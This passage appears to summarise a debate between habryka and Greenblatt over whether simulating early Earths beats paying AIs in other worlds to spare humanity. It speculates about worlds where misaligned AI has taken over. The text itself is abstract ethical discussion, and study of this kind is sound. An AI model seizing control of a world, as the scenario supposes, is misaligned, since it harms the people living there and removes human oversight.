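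habryka suggests a cheaper way to create more worlds in which humanity survives, which is to simulate early Earths and let their people live. By the earlier brain estimates, a billion years of eight billion minds would take a planet-sized computer about a quarter of a second. He thinks this might be a better use of resources than paying AIs in other worlds, although he doesn't plan to do it himself. But it would create new people without rescuing anyone whose real world had fallen to an AI. Greenblatt thinks that ordinary morality cares about those real people, and that it would approve of bailing out strangers who would have done the same for us.
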